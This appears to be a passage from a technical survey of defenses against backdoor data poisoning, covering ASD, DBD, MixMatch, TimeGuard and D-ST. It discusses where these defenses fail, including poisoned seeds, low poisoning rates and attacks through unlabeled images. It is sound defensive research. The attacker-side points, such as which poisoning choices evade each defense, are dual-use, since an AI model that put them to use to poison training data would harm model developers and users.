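The method depends on the copy learning the backdoor in its one epoch. It probably does, because ordinary training learns poisoned samples quickly. All the poisoned samples have the same label and, in most attacks, similar triggers, so training on each one helps the copy learn the others. An image of a cat in an odd pose has little in common with other images, so training on the rest of the dataset helps the copy learn it much less. ASD uses the copy only for ranking, so the real network never trains on the suspicious labels.

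The example below uses invented probabilities to show the effect on the ranking. The network and its copy each assign a probability to the given label of an easy clean image, a hard clean image and a poisoned image. The losses use the same weights and constant as the DBD example above ($0.1$, $1$ and $A = -4$).

| Sample | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction |
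|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| Hard clean | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.83 | 3.59 | 0.24 |
| Poisoned | 0.02 | 0.95 | 4.31 | 0.21 | 4.11 |

Before the test, the hard clean image has nearly the same loss as the poisoned one, 3.83 against 4.31. But the two are at opposite ends of the ranking by loss reduction, and the hard image is the first to get its label back. The easy image is in between because the network recognizes it but is not yet fully confident, so its loss can still fall. Meta-split therefore tends to select hard images before easy ones, though half of the dataset leaves room for many of both.

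To check this on real data, Gao and colleagues defined hard clean samples as the 5,000 with the highest loss and counted how many entered the pool during 30 epochs. They report that ASD admitted these samples under all four attacks they plotted.

They also tracked how much poison entered the trusted pool. The figure never rose above 1.2% during training under WaNet, and it peaked at 1.1% under the input-aware attack. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. At a 5% poisoning rate, 1.2% would be 300 images in a 25,000-sample pool, but only 30 of the 2,500 poisoned samples. The smaller number seems more plausible, because Li and colleagues found that 250 poisoned images were enough for several attacks, and WaNet's success rate against ASD was only 1.7%. By the same measure, DBD peaked at 9.2% under the input-aware attack, which then succeeded every time.

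### Adding meta-split to DBD

Meta-split needs a network without a backdoor, which the defender can get by any method. DBD has such a network after its second stage, and its third stage ranks samples by loss and trains on the two pools. Gao and colleagues replaced the loss ranking with meta-split and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The swap was probably easy, since they built their public code mainly on DBD's.

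The combination reached more than 91% clean accuracy with attack success below 4%, and it needed much less training. This fits the explanation that DBD learns slowly because its loss ranking keeps excluding the hard clean images.

The speedup applies only to the third stage. A defender still has to do the self-supervised training first, which took 1,000 epochs when Gao and colleagues ran DBD. The faster version may also defend slightly less well, because Huang and colleagues measured attack success rates below 2% for the original DBD against the same four attacks. This comparison is rough because they ran DBD under different settings.

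### How the test can go wrong

Meta-split works only if the copy learns the trigger and the easy images, but not the hard ones, in its one epoch. Gao and colleagues found that changing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the number of updated layers could spoil the ranking. The table shows how, using variations of the invented example. Each cell gives the loss reduction, with the new probability of the given label in parentheses.

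| Training of the copy | Easy clean (from 0.70) | Hard clean (from 0.10) | Poisoned (from 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1.03 (0.95) | 0.24 (0.15) | 4.11 (0.95) |
| Too many epochs | 1.20 (0.99) | 3.42 (0.90) | 4.27 (0.99) |
| Learning rate too low | 0.08 (0.72) | 0.10 (0.12) | 2.24 (0.50) |

With too many epochs, the copy also learns the hard images. Their loss falls sharply, which puts them near the poisoned samples, as they were under the plain loss ranking. With a low learning rate, the copy barely learns the easy images, so their loss falls as little as that of the hard ones and they take up places in the pool. In both cases the pool contains fewer hard images, and Gao and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell. Updating too few layers had the same effect as a low learning rate.

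Updating all the layers is worse, at least when few samples are poisoned. Gao and colleagues found that, at a 1% poisoning rate, it narrowed the gap between poisoned and clean samples so much that enough poisoned samples entered the pool to create a backdoor. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a batch of 128 images contains only one or two poisoned samples, so the copy trains on the trigger very little, while the extra layers give it more ways to fit the clean images.

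ASD's default settings also seem a little weaker when poison is rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, Blended succeeded 3.9% of the time and WaNet 3.6%, but neither exceeded 1.9% at rates between 5% and 20%. BadNets showed no such pattern. An attacker who expects this defense could therefore sensibly choose a low poisoning rate, although a backdoor that works 4% of the time is still weak.

A defender could notice one of these failures more easily than the other. A drop in clean accuracy shows up on any set of correctly labeled test images, so the defender can tune the learning rate and the number of epochs to avoid it. A surviving backdoor shows up only with the trigger, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell that the copy has updated too many layers. The settings need some tuning. Gao and colleagues lowered the copy's learning rate from 0.015 to 0.01 for MobileNet, a small image network,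 and raised it to 0.02 for a dataset of faces.

Meta-split fails completely if the real network already has the backdoor. A poisoned sample's loss is then already low and can hardly fall further. If the probability of its label goes from 0.95 to 0.99, the loss falls by 0.16, which is less than for either clean sample in the intended case. Meta-split would therefore add that sample to the trusted pool among the first. This means stage 3 can't repair a mistake from the first two stages and would probably make it worse.

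The loss ranking in stage 2 has the same weakness, the feedback that Wang, Karami and colleagues suspected in DBD. In an example from the input-aware attack, Gao and colleagues tracked the predictions for an image of a dog with the trigger. DBD's confidence in "cat", the target label, rose steadily to 0.75. ASD first predicted "horse" with low confidence and ended at 0.77 for "dog".

### How many seeds are enough

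ASD thus depends on the seeds for a clean start. Gao and colleagues repeated the defense on CIFAR-10 with fewer seeds. The left column gives the total number of seeds, so ten means one image per class. The other cells give clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Seeds | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.6 / 0 | 85.9 / 99.7 | 92.5 / 99.1 | 93.0 / 3.6 |
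| 50 | 91.4 / 4.8 | 92.7 / 6.2 | 86.8 / 10.4 | 93.0 / 2.4 |
| 100 (default) | 93.4 / 1.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 | 93.7 / 1.6 | 93.1 / 0.9 |

With ten seeds, the Blended and WaNet attacks succeeded almost every time. Blended is more worrying because clean accuracy was still 92.5%, so the defender would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

The growth schedule may explain why so few seeds are not enough. Under the same schedule, the network would choose ten new "cat" labels at the sixth epoch, having seen only one verified cat. At a 5% poisoning rate, a third of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned if the attacker took all the poisoned images from other classes. A network that can't yet recognize cats would choose more or less at random, so about three of its ten choices would contain the trigger. The feedback described above would then begin.

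With ten seeds, ASD failed differently against BadNets. The network assigned no triggered images to the target label, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower than with 100 seeds. It may have predicted "cat" very rarely, which would lower both attack success and clean accuracy. The table appears to give one run per cell, and some values look erratic; clean accuracy under Blended, for example, was lower with 50 seeds than with ten. The collapse at ten seeds is too large to be noise, but the table does not show exactly how many seeds ASD needs to be reliable.

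With 100 seeds, it makes little difference which images the defender uses. Gao and colleagues drew five random sets and found average clean accuracies between 92.5% and 93.2% and average attack success rates between 1.5% and 2.2%, depending on the attack. The standard deviations were all below one percentage point.

### Where clean seeds could come from

ASD needs only a hundred clean images. Gao and colleagues exaggerate its advantage by comparing this with 10,000 for earlier defenses. Those defenses include Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images do not activate, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which retrains a backdoored network with the help of a cleaner one. In their own experiments, Gao and colleagues gave each of these two methods 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, still 25 times as many as ASD needs.

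The defender can't safely draw the seeds at random from the poisoned dataset. If a third of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned, the chance that ten of them are all clean is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. A poisoned seed would also do more damage than other poisoned samples, because stage 1 never removes its seeds. It would make up a tenth of the trusted "cat" labels for the first five epochs and stay in the pool until epoch 60.

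In a dirty-label attack, a person can screen out poisoned images by looking at them, since 100 images don't take long to check. Clean-label attacks are harder to screen out this way. The label-consistent attack in the DBD experiments poisoned 1,250 of the 5,000 cat images, so ten random cat images would include two or three poisoned ones on average, all with the right label. The person would have to notice the small square in the corner or the slight distortion of the picture.

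Seeds are safer if they come from a source the attacker could not access. Gao and colleagues report that ASD also works with seeds from a different dataset, so a defender could use a trusted public collection that contains the same classes, or take new photographs.

### Growing a pool with no seeds at all

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grows a trusted pool without any verified samples. It defends models that forecast time series, such as traffic readings from a network of road sensors. An attacker poisons the training data by inserting a trigger into some of the series, followed by the values the attacker wants the model to predict whenever it sees the trigger. The model trains on short windows of data, learning to predict the later values in each window from the earlier ones. TimeGuard keeps a separate trusted pool of windows for each series, because an attacker often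 alters only some of the series.

Two filters replace the seeds. One trains a second model for ten epochs to predict the past from the future and keeps the 20% of windows it predicts best. The reasoning is that the attacker has linked the trigger to what follows it, and this link doesn't help when the data runs backward. The other filter keeps the 20% of windows that are least like their nearest neighbors. Using a simplified model of forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues show that a backdoor works better when the poisoned windows are close to the triggered input, so successful poison tends to form tight clusters. The first pool contains only windows that pass both filters.

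After ten epochs, the pool starts to grow and eventually reaches half of the data, the same limit as in ASD. To enter, a window must have a low loss and be unlike the windows still outside the pool, where most of the poison should be. Unlike ASD and DBD, TimeGuard leaves the suspicious windows out of the training loss, so there is no semi-supervised learning.

The table shows how much each part contributes on a traffic dataset against BackTime, an attack that generates a different trigger for each sample. For triggered inputs, the error measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's target, so a good defense has a high error on triggered inputs and a low error on clean ones.

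| Version | Error on clean inputs | Error on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Without the two starting filters | 18.3 | 38.6 |
| Growing the pool by loss alone | 20.1 | 22.9 |

Growing the pool by loss alone, as ASD does in its first two stages, removed most of the protection. Nguyen and colleagues also tried ABL and ESTI, a 2025 defense that relies on the training loss too, and neither did much better than no defense, with triggered errors of 14.5 and 15.9. They found that the loss on poisoned windows became almost the same as on clean ones within the first few epochs. A forecast is a set of continuous values rather than a choice between classes, so a poisoned window isn't plainly mislabeled the way a truck labeled "cat" is.

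The starting filters made little difference against BackTime. They mattered somewhat more against a simple fixed trigger, where removing both lowered the triggered error from 104.7 to 91.8, but growing the pool by loss alone lowered it further, to 76.4. In ASD's results with ten seeds, however, a poor start was enough to ruin the defense against two of the four attacks. TimeGuard may recover from a poor start more easily because its distance rule doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so the poisoned windows still look just as alike after the model begins to learn the backdoor.

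## Training on both pools with MixMatch

After splitting the dataset, DBD and ASD have to train a good classifier on images at least half of which have no labels. Both use MixMatch, which Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) designed for datasets with few labels. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, MixMatch had an error rate of 11.08%, compared with 36.03% for the next best method they tried. With 4,000 labels, its error rate fell to 6.24%, close to the 4.17% they got from ordinary training on all 50,000. A defense that keeps 25,000 correct labels should therefore lose little accuracy by discarding the rest.

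### One training step

MixMatch takes equal-sized batches of labeled and unlabeled images. DBD and ASD both use a batch size of 64. Suppose one of the unlabeled images is a dog with the trigger square in its corner, and the defense has discarded its label, "cat".

MixMatch first uses random flips and crops to make one altered copy of each labeled image and two of each unlabeled image. The network then predicts class probabilities for both copies of an unlabeled image of a dog. It might give the first copy probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "horse", and the second, a worse crop, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. MixMatch averages the two predictions to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

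MixMatch then sharpens this average, which moves probability toward the leading class. For a distribution $p$ and a temperature $T$,

$$\text{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Berthelot and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 in all their experiments, and both defenses use the same value. The formula then squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the guessed label becomes about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). A lower $T$ would bring the probability of "dog" closer to 1.

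The next step, MixUp, blends the images in pairs. MixMatch puts the 64 labeled images and the 128 unlabeled copies into one list, shuffles it, and uses it to give each image a partner. For an image $x_1$ with label distribution $p_1$ and a partner $x_2$ with $p_2$, it draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, takes $\lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1 - \lambda)$, and computes

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1 - \lambda') x_2, \qquad p' = \lambda' p_1 + (1 - \lambda') p_2$$

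Taking the maximum ensures that the first image makes up at least half of the blend. With the distribution that Berthelot and colleagues recommend as a starting point, it contributes 78% on average. If the first image is a labeled ship, the second is the triggered dog, and $\lambda'$ is 0.8, the network's input is a ship with a faint dog and a faint square over it. The target is then 80% "ship", 13% "dog", 5% "cat" and 2% "horse".

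Two-thirds of the images in the list are unlabeled, so most labeled images are mixed with an unlabeled one. Guessed labels therefore affect the supervised loss as well as the unsupervised one.

Finally, MixMatch computes the two losses. Let $\mathcal{X}'$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ be the blended labeled and unlabeled images, $f(x)$ the network's predicted distribution, $H$ the cross-entropy and $c$ the number of classes:

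$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|} \sum_{(x,p) \in \mathcal{X}'} H(p, f(x)) \; + \; \lambda_u \, \frac{1}{c\,|\mathcal{U}'|} \sum_{(u,q) \in \mathcal{U}'} \lVert q - f(u) \rVert^2$$

MixMatch uses squared distance as the loss for unlabeled images because it has an upper limit, so a badly wrong guessed label harms training less than it would under cross-entropy. MixMatch treats the guessed labels as fixed when it updates the weights.

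### Settings in the two defenses

| Setting | Original MixMatch | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on CIFAR-10 | 250 to 4,000 | 25,000 | 100, rising to 25,000 |
| Weight $\lambda_u$ on CIFAR-10 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| Weight $\lambda_u$ on the ImageNet subset | – | 6 | 15 |
| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | – | 190 | 120 |
| New split | – | Every epoch | Every epoch |

Huang and colleagues write that they follow the original paper's settings, but their weight of 15 on the unlabeled loss is a fifth of the original 75 for CIFAR-10. The squared distance between two distributions is at most 2, or 0.2 after dividing by the ten classes, so the unlabeled images can add at most 15 to the loss with a weight of 75 and at most 3 with a weight of 15. For comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. The lower weight makes sense for a defender, who has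 many more labels than MixMatch needs and more reason to distrust the guessed labels, although neither defense paper explains the choice.

The equal batch sizes matter most for ASD. In its first five epochs, the trusted pool contains only the 100 seed images, yet these make up half of the images drawn for training, and each appears in roughly two of every three batches. Later, when the trusted pool holds 25,000 images, each appears about once in 390 batches.

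### Why the triggered dog becomes a "dog"

The discarded label doesn't affect the guess, which depends only on what the network has learned from other images. In DBD's BadNets test, the trusted pool contained 25,000 labeled samples, only eight of them poisoned. The network was trained on thousands of correctly labeled dogs and almost no images linking the square to "cat", so it classifies the image by the dog's fur and ears.

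Training on the guess makes the network more confident in it. If the network learned the guess of 0.66 exactly and MixMatch sharpened it again, the next guess would be 0.87 and the one after that 0.98. In real training, confidence rises more slowly and less regularly because the network must also fit the other images and MixUp keeps blending the targets.

The guessed labels also help prevent the backdoor. A triggered dog now trains the network toward "dog" and a triggered truck toward "truck". The square appears with so many different labels that it doesn't help predict any of them. Wang, Karami and colleagues used the same effect deliberately when they relabeled rejected images and put them back into the training set.

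Some guessed labels will be wrong, but most of these errors are harmless. If the network labels a triggered dog as a horse, that label still weakens the link between the square and "cat". The network will also label some triggered dogs as cats, but it makes this error on ordinary dogs too, so the trigger still doesn't help it predict the label.

Repeating the split helps keep wrong labels out of training. As long as the network classifies a dog image labeled "cat" as a dog, the label has a high loss, so the next split leaves the image in the suspicious pool, where its label is discarded.

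Gao and colleagues also credit MixMatch's "strong data augmentation" with helping to destroy the trigger. This claim is less convincing because standard MixMatch only flips and crops images. MixUp does fade the trigger, but the Blended attack works with a pattern mixed in at 10%, so a faded trigger may still work.

### What each part of DBD contributes

Huang and colleagues tested DBD with parts removed or replaced. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

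| Version | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| DBD, but with a backbone trained on the given labels | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
| Self-supervised backbone, final layers trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
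| The same with SCE | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
| The same with SCE, then more training on the trusted half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

The defense fails if the backbone is trained on the given labels. Every attack then succeeds at least 98% of the time, even though the later stages, including 190 epochs of MixMatch, are unchanged. The backbone has already learned the trigger before MixMatch starts, and MixMatch can't remove the backdoor. The poisoned samples presumably have low loss and so keep their labels.

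Training the backbone without labels provides most of the protection, lowering attack success to between 5% and 12%, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 12 to 14 points. Switching to SCE helps mainly against Blended. Training the final layers further on the trusted half lowers attack success again, but clean accuracy falls another 3 to 4 points because those layers now train on half as many images.

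The last step raises clean accuracy on BadNets from about 79% to 92%, and the gains on the other attacks are similar. This step also retrains the backbone, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the unlabeled images. A fair test of semi-supervised learning would compare it with training the whole network on the 25,000 trusted images alone, but Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Part of the last drop in attack success may also have little to do with the backdoor. If a network with 79% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label 2.3% of non-cat images "cat" with no trigger at all. At 92.4% accuracy, the figure would be 0.8%. The measured attack success rates on BadNets, 4.02% and 0.96%, are not much higher. The network may have had hardly any backdoor left before MixMatch and simply made fewer mistakes afterward. The share of untriggered images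 that the network labels "cat" would settle this, but the paper does not report it.

### Replacing MixMatch

Gao and colleagues ran ASD with two other semi-supervised methods. UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) takes the network's prediction for a mildly altered copy of an image and trains the network to give the same prediction for a heavily altered copy. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, also uses heavily altered copies and adds a task in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated. The cells again give clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

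| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 93.4 / 1.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 | 93.7 / 1.6 | 93.1 / 0.9 |
| UDA | 92.6 / 2.1 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 91.9 / 2.3 | 92.1 / 2.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 91.6 / 1.4 | 91.9 / 0 | 91.5 / 1.0 | 91.1 / 0.1 |

All three semi-supervised methods keep attack success below 3%. MixMatch has the highest clean accuracy, but Gao and colleagues ran all three with settings they had chosen for MixMatch. The defense evidently doesn't depend on details of MixMatch such as MixUp, which UDA doesn't use. But all three methods rely on guessed labels, so this experiment can't show whether a method without them would be safer.

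### How guessed labels can rebuild the backdoor

Sharpening favors whichever class has the highest probability. If the network gives the triggered dog 0.5 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", sharpening moves the guess toward "cat". Once enough poisoned samples have kept their labels for the network to learn the trigger, sharpening reinforces the attack, and each new split leaves more poisoned samples with their labels.

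A process like this should have a tipping point, and Gao and colleagues seem to have found one by putting poisoned samples among ASD's 100 seeds. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
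| 4 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 5.4 | 98.9 |

Blended succeeded 0.8% of the time with three poisoned seeds and 99.9% of the time with four, and clean accuracy in the four-seed case stayed at 93.1%. These look like single runs, so the exact threshold may vary, but a very small increase in the number of poisoned seeds can make the defense fail.

The result shows, as Gao and colleagues say, that ASD tolerates a few poisoned seeds, but the margin is small. Poisoned samples have the target label, so any poisoned seeds would be among the ten labeled "cat". If a third of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned, a defender who draws ten of them at random has a 44% chance of getting four or more poisoned images.

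Two other experiments fit the same explanation. When Gao and colleagues skipped ASD's first stage, the two pools were close to a random split and the defense failed. They used a 20% poisoning rate for BadNets, Blended and WaNet in this test, so a random half of the data would have contained about 5,000 poisoned samples. When they made the trusted pool grow faster in the first stage, many poisoned samples entered it and ASD failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

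### DBD and the input-aware attack

DBD's clearest failure on CIFAR-10 is against the input-aware attack, which Huang and colleagues did not test. When Gao and colleagues tested it, DBD had a clean accuracy of 91.6% and an attack success rate of 100%, while ASD had 93.2% and 1.3%. The split rate, their measure of how much poison entered the trusted pool, peaked at 9.2% for DBD and 1.1% for ASD.

The contrast between the two helps to work out what the split rate is a percentage of. It could be the share of the trusted pool that is poisoned or the share of all poisoned samples that are in the trusted pool. With 2,500 poisoned samples and a trusted pool of 25,000, the two readings differ by a factor of ten:

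| Split rate | As a share of the trusted pool | As a share of all poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| DBD, 9.2% | 2,300 images | 230 images |
| ASD, 1.1% | 275 images | 28 images |

DBD's result favors the larger numbers, although ASD's low attack success seemed to favor the smaller ones. A network that classifies every triggered test image as "cat" should also have a low loss on most of the poisoned training images. DBD ranks images by loss, so it should keep the labels of most of the poisoned ones, and a count of 2,300 out of 2,500 fits this much better than 230. For ASD, the peak may have come early, when the pool was small. The pool has 1,200 labels at the end of the first stage, and 1.1% of that is only 13 images.

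The split rate is therefore most likely a share of the trusted pool. However, the 33.2% that Gao and colleagues report for ABL under WaNet fits neither reading. ABL isolates only 500 images and trains on the other 49,500. At most 5% of those 49,500 images can be poisoned, and they must include at least 80% of all poisoned samples. The 33.2% may have been calculated from the isolated images instead.

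Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to DBD's second stage, which trains the final layer on all the labels, including the poisoned ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because DBD trains the same way against BadNets and WaNet, where it works, and the final layer can learn the trigger only if the frozen features respond to it. It seems more likely that the self-supervised backbone had learned something common to the input-aware triggers, which the second stage then connected to "cat". Checking where the poisoned images lie in the feature space would help to test this.

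The variety of triggers is probably not the cause, because another attack that draws its triggers from a distribution succeeded only 0.4% of the time when Huang and colleagues tested it against DBD. The dataset matters too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the input-aware attack also succeeded every time against DBD on GTSRB traffic signs, but never on the ImageNet subset.

### Backdoors from unlabeled images alone

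A backdoor can form even when every label the network trains on is correct. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave a network 250 clean labels from CIFAR-10 and poisoned only the unlabeled images. Their attacker altered 500 images of the target class, or 1% of the dataset, and put a trigger in all four corners of each. The attacker didn't know the network's architecture and didn't control any labels.

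The researchers trained with FixMatch, which resembles UDA but turns each guess into a single class and ignores guesses with confidence below 0.95. Before adding the trigger, they perturbed the images to make them harder to recognize, as in the label-consistent attack. Semi-supervised training was more vulnerable than ordinary training on all the labels. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on average with FixMatch, compared with 82.6% when the network trained on the same images in the ordinary way. With no perturbation, the figures were 73.7% and 32.9%.

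The backdoor formed suddenly. For much of training, attack success stayed low while the share of poisoned images that the network confidently assigned to the target class slowly grew. Then nearly all poisoned images switched to the target class within a short time, including some that the network had confidently assigned to other classes. This is the clearest direct observation of the feedback that also threatens DBD and ASD.

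Perturbing the images too strongly made the attack fail. At 32 levels, the network's guesses for the poisoned images were spread over many classes, and it learned to ignore the trigger. However, replacing 25 of the 500 moderately perturbed images with strongly perturbed ones made an attack on the automobile class slightly stronger, while replacing 125 made it fail. Connor and Emanuele conclude that the attacker needs most guesses to agree on one class, plus a few confusing images that force the network to rely on the trigger.

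This helps explain why DBD and ASD can usually train on poisoned images safely. In a typical dirty-label attack, the poisoned images come from many classes, so the network's guesses for them are spread out, as they are for the strongly perturbed images. The protection might be weaker if an attacker poisoned only images of dogs. The guesses would then agree on "dog", and the network might learn to predict "dog" whenever the trigger is present. The attack success rate would not reflect this, because it counts only triggered images that the network labels "cat". Neither defense paper reports an attack with a single source class.

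The FixMatch results may not carry over fully to MixMatch, which Connor and Emanuele did not test. They tested UDA on one target class, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for FixMatch. The trigger also has to survive FixMatch's heavy image alterations. An 8×8 patch in one corner worked 94.5% of the time, but a 4×4 patch worked only 1.4% of the time. MixMatch alters images less, so smaller triggers might work against it. The attack still worked when the number of clean labels was raised to 40,000.

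Huang and colleagues set aside an earlier backdoor attack on semi-supervised learning because, they write, it also needs control over other parts of training. That objection doesn't apply to Connor and Emanuele's attack, in which the attacker only alters images.

Connor and Emanuele suggest that a defender could remove images whose guessed label changes abruptly during training, but they didn't test this. They also point out that Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need labels, so they can't screen unlabeled data. But users of DBD or ASD still have the suspicious labels they excluded from training and could use them to look for poison.

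### When the discarded label was correct

Discarding a correct label gives no direct protection, so DBD's success against the label-consistent attack must have another cause. If the attack's perturbations scatter the poisoned cat images among other classes, as Huang and colleagues propose, the labels guessed for these images would also be spread across classes, and the network would learn to ignore the trigger.

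If that is the reason, weaker perturbations could be more dangerous. Both defense papers tested the label-consistent attack with changes of up to 16 and 32 levels. Connor and Emanuele found that the attack failed on the automobile class when they perturbed all 500 images by up to 16 levels, but at 8 levels it worked well against every target class they tried. Their trigger and training method differed from those in the defense papers, so only a test of DBD and ASD at 8 levels would show whether these defenses have the same weakness.

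## Splitting by how features change when an image is transformed

DBD and ASD judge labels by their loss, which requires a network that hasn't learned the backdoor. *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) instead deliberately trains a network that has the backdoor, rotates and shifts every training image, and measures how much its features change. The images whose features change least keep their labels.

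### Why poisoned images move further

Chen and colleagues suspected that poisoned images cluster together after normal training because the network overfits to the trigger, which varies much less from image to image than the objects do. To test this, they rotated the images and plotted the features again. The poisoned images no longer clustered together, and each now lay close to its true class. Clean images moved too, but much less.

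They call their measure of this movement feature consistency towards transformations (FCT). If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ and $x'$ for the transformed image,

$$\text{FCT}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2^2$$

Despite the name, a high value means the features are inconsistent. The formula doesn't include the image's label, which affects the value only through the network's training.

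Suppose the network computes just three features, which respond to cats, trucks and the trigger square. The values below are invented.

| Image | Features before | Features after | FCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Truck with the square, labeled "cat" | (0, 1, 6) | (0, 3, 1) | 4 + 25 = 29 |
| The same truck, if the trigger survives | (0, 1, 6) | (0, 1, 5) | 1 |

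Rotating the cat makes it slightly harder to recognize. Rotating the truck moves the square out of its corner, so the network stops responding to the square and responds more to the truck. If the network still recognizes the square after rotation, as in the last row, the poisoned image's features change even less than the clean image's, and the poisoned image looks more trustworthy.

### Choosing the transformations

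The default is a rotation by a random angle below 180°, followed by a horizontal and vertical shift. Two years earlier, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had recommended a simpler defense that flips or resizes each test image before classifying it. This can change a trigger's appearance and location, and a fixed trigger may stop working when it moves. *Lite-BD* (2026) compares ten transformations, including blurring, JPEG compression and a 15° rotation, as ways to disable triggers at test time.

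Chen and colleagues tried all 36 ordered pairs of six transformations: rotation, shifting, flipping, cropping, blurring and erasing a random rectangle. Most pairs identified poisoned and clean samples almost perfectly under BadNets and Blended. Flipping twice failed because it restores the original image. Pairs that ended with erasing did slightly worse, probably because a random rectangle often misses the trigger.

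### From a ranking to three groups

The network that computes the features needs only two epochs of normal training, after which the backdoor works on more than 90% of the poisoned training images. Chen and colleagues leave out the usual random crops and flips during this training because those would make the trigger harder to learn.

This was enough to separate the two kinds of image in dirty-label attacks but not in clean-label ones. When a truck labeled "cat" loses its trigger, its features move from the trigger cluster to the trucks, which are far away. A poisoned cat moves only to the other cats, and these lie right next to the trigger cluster. The defense therefore trains the network for a few more epochs to push the average features of the ten labeled classes apart. If $c_i$ is the average for class $i$ and $N$ the number of classes, it minimizes

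$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{c_i \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i \rVert \, \lVert c_j \rVert}$$

In a clean-label test, this raised the squared distance between the poisoned and clean images of the target class from 0.25 to 4.96, and the ranking then separated them. It isn't obvious why, because the formula only pushes apart images with different labels, and these all have the same label.

The defense then ranks all the training images by FCT and divides them at two fixed thresholds:

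| Group | Rule | Images on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Lowest 20% | 10,000 |
| Uncertain | Middle 75% | 37,500 |
| Poisoned | Highest 5% | 2,500 |

The uncertain group usually contains many poisoned images. In the main dirty-label experiments, the attacker poisons 10% of the images outside the target class, which is 4,500 images. The poisoned group holds only 2,500 images, so at least 2,000 of the poisoned images must be in the remaining groups.

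### D-ST: training from scratch

Distinguishment and Secure Training (D-ST) uses the three groups to train a new network in two stages. The first stage trains the layers that compute features, and only the clean group keeps its labels:

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{uncertain}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}} \ell_{\text{CTL}}(x) \; + \sum_{\substack{x_i, x_j \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \\ y_i = y_j}} \ell_{\text{S-CTL}}(x_i, x_j)$$

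The first term is SimCLR's contrastive loss. The second is a supervised version that also pulls together views of different images with the same label. A dog image in the uncertain group therefore has to match only other views of itself, while one in the clean group also has to match the other clean dog images. This stage lasts 200 epochs.

The second stage trains only the final layer, for ten epochs. It ignores the uncertain group and minimizes

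$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y) \; - \; \frac{\lambda_p}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y)$$

This step uses the poisoned group's labels again but subtracts their loss, so the final layer learns not to predict "cat" for those images. ABL unlearns its isolated samples in the same way. The subtracted loss has a weight $\lambda_p$ of only 0.001. Setting it to zero raised attack success, and larger values lowered clean accuracy.

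Unlike MixMatch, D-ST never guesses labels, so a triggered truck in the uncertain group affects the features but never trains the network toward any class. This prevents the feedback through guessed labels that threatens DBD and ASD. But the final layer learns classes from only 10,000 labels, compared with 25,000 in the other two defenses.

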